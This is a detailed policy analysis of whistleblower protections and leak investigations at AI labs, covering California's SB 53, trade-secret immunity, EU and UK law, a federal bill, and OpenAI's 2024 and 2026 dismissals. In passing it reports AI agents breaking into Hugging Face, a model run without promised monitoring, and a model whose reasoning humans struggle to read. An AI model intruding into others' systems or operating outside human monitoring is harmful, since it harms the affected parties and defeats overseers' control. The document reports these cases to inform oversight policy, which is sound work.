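| Compartment agreement | Discussing a named project with anyone not on its list, including colleagues | The lab, by removing access, dismissing the person or suing | The same reports to officials; in California, also some reports to staff who can investigate |
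| Government secrecy | Giving classified information to anyone without a clearance and a need for it | The government, by prosecuting, suing or withdrawing a clearance | Reports to inspectors general and Congress through approved channels |

Few critics of the labs object to the duty to protect trade secrets, since it covers what a competitor or a spy would want. But employment contracts usually cover almost any internal information, so a failed safety test might be confidential even if it has no commercial value.

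Non-disparagement clauses don't protect secrets. A former employee who criticises a lab's published safety policy reveals nothing useful to a spy, so a lab could drop the clause without weakening its security. Such contracts can be very effective at silencing people. According to Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, Meta used an arbitration clause to stop Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director at Facebook, from promoting her critical book about the company. On stage in London in late 2025, she mimed sealed lips whenever the conversation came close to the subject of Facebook.

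The compartment agreements recommended in the proposals for securing algorithmic insights mostly restrict conversations inside the company. An engineer bound by one can still write to a state attorney general, but might break the agreement by asking a friend on another team whether a test result looks strange. Whistleblowing laws protect formal reports but rarely protect such questions, even though much internal oversight begins with them.

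A company can't impose or waive government secrecy. It can give a project a codeword and a list of members, but only the government can classify the information, and only if the government owns it, controls it, or had it produced. For a lab, meeting that condition would usually require a government contract.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to develop advanced AI responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign exit papers with a non-disparagement clause, and he refused. In a statement reproduced in thezvi's *OpenAI #8*, Kokotajlo said it was clear that he would lose his vested equity, a stake in the company that he had already earned as pay, within 60 days if he did not sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that his equity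 was worth nearly $2 million and that the clause would have lasted for life.

The terms became public in May, and OpenAI withdrew them after the press coverage. What would happen to people who had already signed was less clear. As thezvi understood it, OpenAI said only that it didn't intend to enforce the old clauses, which is weaker than cancelling them because a company can change its intentions.

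On 4 June, 13 current and former employees published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI signed anonymously. The letter argued that employees were among the few people who could hold the labs to account, and that ordinary whistleblower laws didn't help because many of the risks weren't illegal. It asked the labs to commit to four principles:

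- no agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested pay
- an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation
- a culture in which staff can raise such concerns in public, as long as they protect trade secrets
- no retaliation against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed

The last principle was much more controversial than the others. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI replied that it would let safety staff disclose secrets on their own judgement, which could be dangerous. He also thought it would damage an informal bargain under which the labs let researchers talk openly about catastrophe as long as they kept confidential information to themselves. The letter's signatories accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed. But each employee would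 still have to judge whether that process had failed, so this limit only partly answers Achiam's concern. Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded by pointing to its anonymous hotline and its board's safety committee.

In July the Washington Post reported on a letter from OpenAI whistleblowers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, the letter alleged that OpenAI's agreements had made workers waive their right to whistleblower rewards and could have penalised them for taking concerns to federal regulators. An SEC rule forbids companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people reporting possible securities violations to the agency. OpenAI said its policy had never barred such reports. Even if that is correct, an employee who reads a broad contract without a lawyer may well believe it forbids reporting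 and stay silent.

### What the labs' own policies now promise

In October 2024, OpenAI became the first frontier lab to publish its policy on raising concerns. In January 2026, it replaced the three-page original with a 13-page version. The *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) lets staff report to outside authorities, including Congress, without telling the company first. It also applies to contractors and makes "AI Safety Concerns" a separate category. These can include a model's unsafe behaviour or the company's failure to follow its own safety framework, and staff can report them anonymously.

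A complaint about misconduct can lead to an investigation, with interviews and a finding. A safety concern leads to a review, which under the policy is not a formal investigation. The compliance team checks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information, and it can pass the matter to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. If an executive has knowingly accepted a serious risk, the team could conclude that the right person made an informed decision. This kind of review may be reasonable for ordinary technical disagreements, but it gives little help to an employee whose complaint is about the executive's judgement.

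*OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), an assessment by the non-profit AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), called OpenAI's policy the most comprehensive of any frontier lab's. It judged that OpenAI had at least partly met eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. But it found no appeal process, no published figures on how the system performs, and no clear sign that staff could enforce the policy's promises in court. Most American tech workers are employed "at will", meaning the company can dismiss them without giving a reason, and a policy by itself usually doesn't change that.

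AIWI also warns that reporting internally may increase the risk of retaliation, citing research in which internal whistleblowers accounted for over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. But most whistleblowers start by reporting inside their company, so internal reporters would make up most of the cases even if outside reports were equally risky. A better reason for caution is a Supreme Court ruling that Dodd-Frank, the 2010 financial reform law, protects only people who have reported to the SEC.

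Around the end of 2025, Anthropic published a narrower policy covering breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI notes that other misconduct falls under policies Anthropic had not made public. In March 2026, Anthropic added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally whether something might be a violation. The informal option could matter more than it seems, since someone who has seen only part of a project often has questions before they are ready to make an accusation. As of January 2026, xAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had published no such policies.

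These policies still treat raising concerns differently from revealing secrets. OpenAI forbids current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures, and gives national security as a reason. Its policy also lists media leaks and taking documents out of the company's systems as misconduct that colleagues should report. The law therefore determines whether an employee may show evidence to an outsider.

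### California's SB 53

The whistleblower provisions of SB 53, the California law that also requires the labs' quarterly risk reports, took effect in January 2026. *Senate Bill No. 53* (California Legislature, 2025) prohibits a frontier developer from retaliating against a "covered employee" for making certain reports, or using a contract to prevent them. The law defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". This clearly includes safety testers, but it excludes independent contractors and may not include engineers who train models. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reported that late amendments to the bill narrowed eligibility.

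A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe one of two things. The first is that the lab's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a "catastrophic risk". The law defines this as a foreseeable risk that a single incident will cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as helping to create a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control.

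The law also protects reports that a lab has violated SB 53 itself. Critics who focus on the catastrophic threshold, as Sayidali and colleagues do, tend to overlook this. Large developers must publish a safety framework and comply with it, so a lab that ignores a safeguard it promised is breaking the law, whether or not anyone could die. Someone who had tried to warn about OpenAI's agents before they broke into Hugging Face would have had trouble with the threshold, because the actual damage was nowhere near $1 billion. They might have argued that the same behaviour could cause far worse damage elsewhere, but a breach of the published framework would have been much easier to prove.

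The protected channels are the state attorney general, a federal authority, a supervisor, and another covered employee with authority to investigate or fix the problem. Journalists aren't on the list. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal process, send monthly updates to the person who reported the problem, and share the reports every quarter with officers and directors, except anyone accused in a report.

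If an employee sues, she must first show that her report contributed to the retaliation. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This heavy burden makes it harder for employers to defend a dismissal by citing another reason, which they can nearly always find. The penalty for ignoring the framework is lighter, at no more than $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it.

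Staff outside the definition still have some protection. California's general whistleblower law covers employees who report violations of any law to the government or to a manager, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of SB 53. An ordinary engineer is therefore protected if she reports that her company violated its framework. If she reports a catastrophic danger that involves no legal violation, she probably has no protection under either law.

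Coverage depends on a person's job, so the number of covered employees can fall without any change in the law. If a lab gives most of its safety testing to AI agents and keeps five of its 50 testers, about 45 fewer people can safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The agents that replace them aren't employees and gain no rights. The attorney general must publish anonymised information about employee reports every year from 2027, which should give the first public indication of whether anyone uses these provisions.

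### Trade secrets, European law and the federal bill

A whistleblower can rarely explain a technical danger without revealing something the company considers secret. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 addresses part of this problem by giving people immunity under trade-secret law if they disclose a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors as well as employees.

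This immunity doesn't cover reporting a danger that breaks no law, disclosing secrets to a journalist, or breaking into files that the person had no right to open. Because it concerns trade-secret law, it is less certain how far it protects someone whom a company sues for breach of contract. But it complements SB 53, because once a published safety promise has legal force, an employee who suspects the company of breaking it suspects a violation of law and can describe the secret details to the attorney general in confidence.

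European law protects a much wider range of people. A 2019 EU directive covers employees, contractors, job applicants, shareholders and others who report breaches of EU law, and the EU's AI Act extends it to breaches of that act. The European Commission opened a secure reporting tool for AI whistleblowers in November 2025, and the directive's protection against retaliation has applied to reports about the AI Act since August 2026. The directive can also protect someone who goes to the press, but only in limited circumstances. According to the European appendix to OpenAI's policy, these include cases where authorities failed to act in time, where the danger to the public is imminent, and where officials might expose the person to retaliation or allow evidence to disappear. This protection for going to the press comes fairly close to the most disputed principle in the Right to Warn letter.

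An engineer in San Francisco could send a report through the Commission's tool, but would probably struggle to get a European court to reverse a dismissal in California. Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act of 1998 covers staff at Google DeepMind's headquarters in London. It protects reports that someone's health or safety is in danger and has no threshold of 50 victims.

The United States has no federal law of this kind for AI workers. Sayidali and colleagues explain that federal law mostly protects private-sector staff who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most state laws cover only reports of illegal conduct, with New York an exception. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, would add federal protections for AI workers.

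The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, whatever their role. It would protect them for reporting a violation of federal law, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, any member of Congress, or someone at the company able to act. Anyone who suffered retaliation could get their job back with double back pay, and no contract could waive these rights or force the dispute into arbitration.

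The bill would also protect people who report security weak enough to let someone steal a leading AI system. An employee who told a regulator that too many people could copy the weights would have the same protection as one who reported a dangerous model. This provision should appeal to both security teams and their critics.

The bill has not become law. It went to the Senate's health and labour committee, and in June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical text as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. In mid-October, Cooper and Burke (2026), in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization Act*, were still comparing the House-passed version with a Senate committee's. Nothing suggests that Congress has enacted the protections since. A coalition letter published by ARI (2026) in September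 listed whistleblower protections among other measures that deserved attention, not among the signatories' minimum demands. That month, Republican senators also blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills, according to *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Congress could even reduce existing protection. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators drafted a bill in September that would let the government block unsafe models and would override state AI laws. Depending on the final wording, the bill could override SB 53, and an engineer in California could lose her state protection before she gained a federal one.

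### One report, before and after classification

Suppose a safety tester at a large California lab discovers that an unreleased model has been doing research inside the company for weeks without the monitoring the lab promised in its published framework. She believes the model is dangerous. Her manager tells her that the monitoring slowed the work and that leadership knows.

Her most useful first step is to check the framework's wording. If the lab promised this monitoring for internal models in its framework, it has probably violated SB 53, and she doesn't have to show that the model could kill anyone. If the lab made the promise only in a staff memo, she needs reasonable cause to believe there is a catastrophic risk. She can ask a lawyer, and the trade-secret immunity covers what she tells the lawyer for the purpose of reporting a suspected violation.

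Next she could use the lab's anonymous process. The lab would owe her monthly updates, and its directors should hear about the complaint within a quarter. Her anonymity might not last in a small team, since perhaps only three people know that the monitoring is off. She can also go directly to the attorney general or a federal authority without reporting internally first, or to the SEC if the lab told investors that the monitoring was running.

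She should describe what she saw and where the records are. If she copies thousands of files to a personal drive, she gives the lab a separate reason to dismiss her, and the law may not excuse the copying. Posting about the model online would be even riskier, because none of the American laws described here clearly protects it.

Now suppose the Defense Department hires the lab to adapt the model for military use and classifies the project. The tester gets a clearance and signs the government's nondisclosure agreement, and the monitoring is still off.

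Several of her earlier options no longer work. She can't give classified details to the California attorney general, to EU officials or to a lawyer without the right clearance. The trade-secret immunity is no defence to charges of disclosing classified information. SB 53 also doesn't apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, and its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government. If the contract doesn't mention monitoring, the lab may still be bound by its promise, but she might be unable to prove the violation without revealing secrets.

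She also gains the federal protection given to employees of defence contractors. It covers reports to the department's inspector general, members of Congress, the officials who manage the contract, or company staff responsible for investigating misconduct. She can report a violation of law related to the contract, gross mismanagement of it, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. Reports of danger are protected without a minimum number of victims, and whether or not assessing risk is part of her job. On paper, an engineer who isn't a covered employee under SB 53 is better protected on the military project than she was before. If the lab retaliates, the inspector general investigates, and she can sue in federal court if the department denies her a remedy or takes more than 210 days to decide.

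The protection is weaker if the customer is an intelligence agency, because the defence-contractor law generally doesn't apply. Another law forbids retaliation against intelligence contractors who report through approved channels, but it leaves enforcement to the executive branch and provides no clear right to sue. A contractor's employee can take an "urgent concern" to the agency's inspector general, who has 14 days to decide whether it seems credible. The head of the agency then has seven days to send it to the congressional intelligence committees. Differences of opinion about public policy don't count as urgent concerns, and an official could easily describe a dispute about acceptable AI risk as a policy difference.

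This procedure can also fail. In 2019 an intelligence officer complained that President Trump had pressed Ukraine to investigate a political rival. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent, but the acting director of national intelligence withheld it from Congress for weeks after the Justice Department advised that it didn't meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". Congress received it after a public dispute.

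| Route | Ordinary project | Classified defence project | Classified intelligence project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager or company hotline | Open | Open if the recipient has access to the project | Open if the recipient has access to the project |
| California attorney general | Open | Closed to classified details | Closed to classified details |
| Inspector general | Of little use without a federal contract | Open and protected | Open, with weaker protection |
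| Congress | Open, but protection is unclear | Open to those authorised to receive the details | Open to the intelligence committees, by a set procedure |
| Lawsuit over retaliation | State court | Federal court, after an investigation | No clear right to sue |
| Press | Risk of dismissal and a lawsuit | Risk of prison | Risk of prison |

Unlike a state attorney general, an inspector general can demand classified records and compare them with the tester's account. But inspectors general are part of the government that ordered the work, and the defence secretary can stop an investigation by the department's inspector general on national-security grounds, although Congress must be told. If the military asked for the monitoring to be off, the tester would be complaining to the lab's customer about the customer's own request, and Congress would probably be her best option.

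A cleared employee who reports a concern is also vulnerable to losing her clearance. Federal rules forbid officials to revoke a clearance as punishment for a lawful report, but appeals go mostly through the executive branch, and courts rarely review clearance decisions. Even if she keeps her clearance, a manager can decide that she no longer needs access to the project. She would then keep her job and salary but lose access to the model.

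An employee on an ordinary project could resign and tell her next employer or the public that she had lost confidence in the lab, as Kokotajlo did, provided she kept the lab's secrets. Once the project is classified, she can still resign, but her duty to protect the classified information has no end date, and she may have to submit anything she writes about the project for government review before publishing it.

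## Leak investigations at AI labs

Whistleblowing law can protect someone who reports a danger to an official, but it doesn't stop a lab from looking for whoever leaked its secrets. The lab usually doesn't know at first whether a leak came from a spy, a gossip or a worried engineer. If investigators treat all three alike, they may punish conduct that internal oversight depends on, but a lab that never investigates leaks can't expect its staff to keep secrets.

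### Four acts that can look alike

| Act | Who receives the information | What the employee usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | A foreign state or a competitor | Money, relief from pressure, or an advantage for the recipient |
| Leak to the press | A journalist | To inform the public or win an internal argument |
| Report of danger | A regulator, a lawmaker or the lab's board | To get someone to deal with the danger |
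| Routine technical exchange | A researcher at another organisation | Help with a problem |

A security team may see only that an employee opened a sensitive file and then messaged an outsider. Suppose an engineer opens the test results for an unreleased model on Monday and sends an encrypted message on Tuesday to a friend at a non-profit that evaluates AI. She may have asked how other people run the same test, warned that her managers ignored the result, or described the model's design. Investigators would need her phone to read the message and find out which.

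A single message can also fit two rows of the table. An engineer who asks a friend why a test gives odd results may reveal how the model works, and if a foreign intelligence service has hacked the friend's laptop, it gets that information whatever the engineer intended. So a lab has good reason to set rules for routine exchanges, though not to treat them as spying.

Labs have to worry about hostile insiders. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) mentions the recent arrest of a Saudi engineer at OpenAI, accused of bugging a room where executives met. The arrest doesn't prove the accusation, and even if it is true, the engineer could have acted for a state, for a rival or out of a private grudge. But an accusation like that would make any security team more suspicious of the next leak.

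### How investigators find a source

Investigators usually start by working out which documents contain the leaked details and who could open them, then check access logs to see who did. They can also search email and chat on company accounts. If the lab gave people slightly different versions of a document, as the proposals for securing algorithmic insights recommend at level 4, a quoted phrase may point to one person. Finally, they interview the people they haven't ruled out and may ask them to unlock their personal phones. Employees can usually refuse, but those employed at will may be fired for it.

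AI greatly reduces the work in the early steps of a leak investigation. In February 2026 The Information reported that OpenAI's security staff were pasting news articles into a special version of ChatGPT that could search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The tool suggested files or channels the details might have come from and listed who had access to them. This narrows the search to people who could have leaked the details, but someone still has to find out who did. There is no public evidence that the tool has identified a leaker, or that OpenAI used it in the dismissals of October 2026. Still, if a search takes minutes instead of days, a lab may investigate leaks it would once have ignored.

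A short access list makes leak investigations easier. In 2017 the news site The Intercept obtained a secret National Security Agency report on Russian hacking. The agency found that six people had printed the report, and that one of them, a contractor named Reality Winner, had emailed the site about a podcast from her work computer. The email would have meant very little if thousands of people had read the report, but because the list was so short, it led the FBI to her within days.

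Suppose the source of a leak is on the access list and fits some pattern, such as opening the file that week and knowing someone at the newspaper, and each innocent person on the list has a 2% chance of fitting it too. If investigators pick at random among the people who fit, their chance of picking the source is (1 − 0.98ⁿ)/(0.02n), where n is the number of people on the list.

| People on the list | Innocent people who fit, on average | Chance of picking the source |
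|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 | 5% |
| 200 | 4 | 25% |
| 40 | 0.8 | 69% |
| 10 | 0.2 | 91% |

A thief who expects to be identified may not steal, which benefits security. The same expectation discourages people from making honest reports, even through an anonymous hotline.

The calculation also assumes that the source is on the list. If the leak came from someone not on the list who overheard a conversation, there is still an 18% chance that a list of ten includes at least one innocent person who fits the pattern, and that person would look almost certainly guilty.

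Leak investigators are insiders themselves. OpenAI has an insider-risk team that works to keep model weights and other secrets inside the company, and Zafar reports in *OpenAI Fires Members Of Team Responsible For Preventing Software Theft* that the company has dismissed some of the team's members. A lab that relies on such a team needs someone outside the team to check how its members use their access to other people's messages.

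### The OpenAI dismissals of October 2026

On 1 September 2026, The Information reported that Astra, a new OpenAI model, used a design that improved performance but made its reasoning harder for humans to read. Free Press Journal, summarising reporting by the Wall Street Journal, says OpenAI suspected a leak and set out to find the source. That month OpenAI's security team called in three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, and asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

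The security team reportedly found chats with an outside researcher in which someone had turned on disappearing messages (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). The researcher worked at Redwood Research at the time and had been on the small team that OpenAI allowed to examine the Hugging Face break-in. He was therefore allowed to know some of OpenAI's secrets, but the company suspected the three of telling him others.

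OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers on 1 October. According to the Wall Street Journal's first account, which Sinkewicz (2026) relayed in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*, the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures".

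A week later the three published a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny being the source of the Astra article. They say the article undermined their efforts to get companies to agree on limits for models that humans can't monitor. They don't believe their dealings with outsiders went beyond what their jobs required, and they say they followed the working norms of the time.

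Each of them also gave a separate account on social media.

| Researcher | Relevant work | Reason they say OpenAI gave | Their answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR, the evaluator, in the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Building agreement between companies on keeping models monitorable | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details, checked with his managers and shared no company secrets |
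| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, asked the IT department to remove it, and reported the mistake within minutes |

Korbak said OpenAI told him only verbally and gave no details of what he had said to METR or when. Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, quotes his description of the meeting, after which a security guard took his badge and walked him out of the building. The three had also heard rumours about a board-level memo that somebody had shared, but they say nobody at OpenAI ever asked them about it.

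OpenAI replied on 9 October that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it had first carried out "a thorough investigation". OpenAI also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It told NPR that all three had violated its policies more than once, and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator. It also released an internal memo in which a research leader "strongly" agreed with the recommendations in the researchers' letter.

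Those recommendations were to keep the promise to embed outside assessors, keep models monitorable, and tell staff clearly how they may work with outside safety organisations. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. Instead, in mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors, including METR.

On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. They also asked whether OpenAI had fired anyone else who raised safety concerns or talked to safety groups. They requested answers by 13 November, but as members of the minority party they couldn't force the company to reply. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly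 by early December.

### What is established and what is disputed

Both sides agree that OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal investigation and cited their handling of information as the reason. Nobody disputes that their jobs included contact with outsiders. The claims about phone checks and disappearing messages come from press reports. OpenAI hasn't published a list of the violations, and nobody has released a message in which any of the three reveals a secret.

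The public accounts differ even on who received the information. Korbak says OpenAI complained about METR, while the later reports concern a researcher at Redwood. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but didn't link it to METR or the Hugging Face investigation. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI had several complaints, but outsiders can't check whether it did.

The main disagreement is about the rules in force at the time. OpenAI says its policies are clear. The three say the Hugging Face investigation was unprecedented and the company was still writing its policies while they worked on it. OpenAI could largely settle this by publishing the relevant policy and the date staff received it. The company's case is much stronger if a written rule banned private chats with outside investigators in July than if that rule was introduced in September.

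The researchers' use of disappearing messages doesn't settle whether they leaked secrets either. People use such messages to hide wrongdoing, but also to keep a stolen phone from exposing years of conversation. Once they are gone, neither OpenAI nor the researchers can show whether the messages contained secrets. A lab could reasonably require its staff to keep records of conversations with outside evaluators, and could dismiss anyone who ignores the requirement after a warning.

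Two of the three researchers had helped to investigate an embarrassing incident, which looks suspicious. But people with that job would have had the most outside contacts, so an honest search for a leak would probably have reached them early too. The three had also campaigned inside the company to keep the workings of its models visible and let outsiders look at them, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* (2026). Their campaign gives OpenAI a possible motive for retaliation and the researchers a possible motive for sharing too much.

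Better evidence of a pretext would be that colleagues who did the same things, but hadn't campaigned for anything, kept their jobs. An employer can punish a real violation selectively, and the usual way to detect this is to compare how it treated other employees who did the same thing. OpenAI has the records needed for that comparison.

### Leopold Aschenbrenner's dismissal in 2024

OpenAI dismissed two researchers in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. The Information identified them as Aschenbrenner, who worked on a safety team, and Pavel Izmailov, who worked on reasoning, and said it was unclear what either had leaked. Silicon UK reported that the dismissals followed an internal investigation.

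In a later podcast interview, summarised by thezvi, Aschenbrenner said he had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop Chinese spies from stealing model weights and algorithmic secrets. He said he sent the memo to the board after a serious security incident, and that the human resources department gave him an official warning. By his account, investigators went through his communications and, before he was dismissed, asked about his team's loyalty to the company and what he did when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023.

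By his account, the leak was a brainstorming document on safety that he had shared with three outside researchers for feedback six months earlier, after removing the confidential parts. OpenAI objected to a line about planning for artificial general intelligence by 2027 or 2028, which he said was already public. It also called him unforthcoming because he couldn't remember who had received the document. He claimed someone told him he would have received only a warning if not for the security memo.

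In July 2024 an OpenAI spokeswoman told the New York Times that the concerns he had raised did not lead to his departure, and that the company disputed his description of its security. Nobody else has confirmed the remark about the memo. If it is accurate, OpenAI punished him partly for telling its own board about a danger, which is very different from espionage.

In both years, OpenAI accused safety researchers of telling outsiders too much, and the researchers replied that they had removed the sensitive parts and followed normal practice. OpenAI may be using leak rules against critics, as some of them believe. Safety researchers, who often work with people at other organisations, may also have got used to sharing more than the company allowed. Either way, OpenAI had two and a half years after the first dispute to write down what researchers may discuss with outsiders, but according to the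 three, staff still couldn't tell what was allowed.

### Dismissals at other AI developers

Meta told The Verge in February 2025 that it had dismissed roughly 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company and expected to dismiss more. The dismissals followed a series of news stories about internal meetings and unannounced products. Most companies would punish such leaks, and there is no sign that the employees were warning about a danger.

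Thinking Machines, an AI start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, parted with its co-founder Barret Zoph in January 2026. Murati told staff that the reason was "unethical conduct", according to a report cited by Fortune (2026). According to Gizmodo, anonymous sources close to the company alleged that Zoph had shared confidential information with competitors, a claim that remains unproven. OpenAI announced within about an hour that it was hiring him. Its applications chief, Fidji Simo, gave a different account in a memo, writing that Zoph had told Murati on Monday that he was thinking of leaving and that she fired him on Wednesday.

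Zoph was accused of leaking to competitors, and nobody suggested that he was reporting a danger. Accusations of leaking seem fairly common when people leave AI companies on bad terms. A safety researcher's dismissal for leaking is therefore weaker evidence of retaliation than it would be if such accusations were rare.

### The case for enforcing the rules

A lab that ignores leaks may also lose legal protection for its trade secrets. American law protects a trade secret only if its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret, so a company that lets favoured employees share confidential information freely could struggle in court against an employee who takes it to a rival.

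Employees are also poor judges of who is safe to tell. Recruiters for foreign intelligence services sometimes pose as supporters of transparency, and a real safety researcher may have a poorly secured phone. A lab that lets employees decide individually what to share is only as secure as the least careful of them. Joshua Achiam raised a similar objection to the Right to Warn letter in 2024.

Leaks can also reduce how much employees see, because managers who expect to read about a meeting in the press invite fewer people to the next one. The three researchers themselves said that the Astra leak had harmed a safety project. OpenAI said in its statement, quoted by ABC News, that its work depends on "a high degree of trust".

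These are good reasons to have rules and enforce them, but they don't justify vague rules or dismissing people without telling them what they did. Employers often have to say little in public to protect an employee's privacy, but that can't explain why Korbak got nothing in writing. A lab could give the person a written reason and let someone outside the management chain review it, without making any secrets public.

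### Whether investigations chill dissent

Wang wrote after her dismissal that the message to everyone still at OpenAI was "raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups, and you could be next". This prediction is plausible and has some support from research on surveillance and on silence at work, though none of that research was done at an AI lab.

*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by roughly a fifth or more after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance in June 2013. Reading the articles was legal and nobody had punished any readers, so knowing that someone might be watching seems to have been enough to deter people. Lab employees have more to lose than Wikipedia readers, but also stronger reasons to speak.

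Many lab employees would keep quiet about their concerns even if the lab stopped all leak investigations. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees for *An Exploratory Study of Employee Silence*, and 85% recalled at least one occasion when they felt unable to raise an important concern with a boss. The interviewees mentioned the fear of looking like a troublemaker more often than the fear of punishment.

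Becoming known as the source seems dangerous. In a 2010 Merit Systems Protection Board survey of US federal employees, about a third of those who thought others had identified them as the source of a report said they had faced reprisals or threats. These are people's own perceptions, and some may have mistaken ordinary management decisions for reprisals. But the finding suggests that a short access list makes reporting riskier, because it makes the source easier to identify.

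Fear may affect what people say they would do more than what they do. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) pooled 26 samples with more than 18,000 people and found that personal and workplace factors were more closely related to stated intentions to report wrongdoing than to actual reporting. So if half of a lab's staff said in a survey that they felt afraid to speak after a dismissal, actual reports might fall by much less than half.

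Before the 2026 dismissals at OpenAI, Daniel Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) of a "chilling effect" on staff there who tried to publish research on the risks of advanced AI. He blamed the communications and lobbying departments' growing influence over what was fit to publish. That influence has little to do with tracing leaks, so some of what looks like fear of investigators may be frustration with a slow or hostile approval process.

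There is also good evidence that the dismissals of Aschenbrenner and Izmailov didn't frighten all of OpenAI's staff into silence. In July 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, an open letter calling for slower development of the most advanced AI so that safety work could catch up. Korbak and colleagues put the number of OpenAI signatories at 394. Only four current OpenAI employees had signed the Right to Warn letter in 2024, all of them anonymously.

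The two letters weren't equally risky to sign, though. The 2024 signers criticised how the labs treated their critics, while the 2026 signers asked for an industry-wide slowdown that some executives also wanted. Signing as one of hundreds is also safer than signing as one of 13, and neither letter required anyone to reveal a secret. The 2026 letter came more than two months before the October dismissals, so it can't show how staff reacted to them. It still helps OpenAI's case, because the company had hundreds of candidates if it wanted to punish people for asking for a slowdown, and there are no reports that it dismissed them in large numbers.

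Months before the Hugging Face break-in, two OpenAI employees warned executives directly that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests, according to the House Democrats' letter, which cites the New York Times. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move quickly for the models to ship on time. In that case, oversight failed because the executives didn't act on the warning.

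People also kept talking to journalists after 1 October. The details of the phone checks reached the press three weeks later, presumably from someone who knew about the investigation. But leaking anonymously to a newspaper is very different from asking an outside expert for advice, so leaks could continue even if people stopped seeking advice.

Employees gain little from talking informally with outside evaluators, so even a small risk of dismissal will probably deter them. Suppose a researcher would lose $1 million in equity if she were dismissed, roughly what Aschenbrenner had at stake. If she thinks such a conversation carries a 1% chance of dismissal, its expected cost to her is $10,000, while the benefit goes mostly to her employer. She will probably skip it, though she might accept a far greater risk if she believed the lab was about to cause a disaster. Leak investigations are therefore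 likely to discourage small, early questions first, which might reveal a problem while it is still easy to fix.

Unclear rules make this worse, since a cautious person who doesn't know what is allowed will avoid even permitted conversations. If OpenAI published a list of topics that staff may discuss with named outside evaluators, the researcher could expect almost no risk of dismissal for an approved conversation, and the company could still dismiss someone who described a secret training method.

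OpenAI could test much of this by using existing records to count the concerns employees raised and the technical questions they sent to outside evaluators each month before and after October. If people are afraid in the way the three describe, the questions should fall more than the formal complaints. An equal fall in both at another lab over the same months would suggest another cause.

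## Outside assessors and other substitutes for lost insiders

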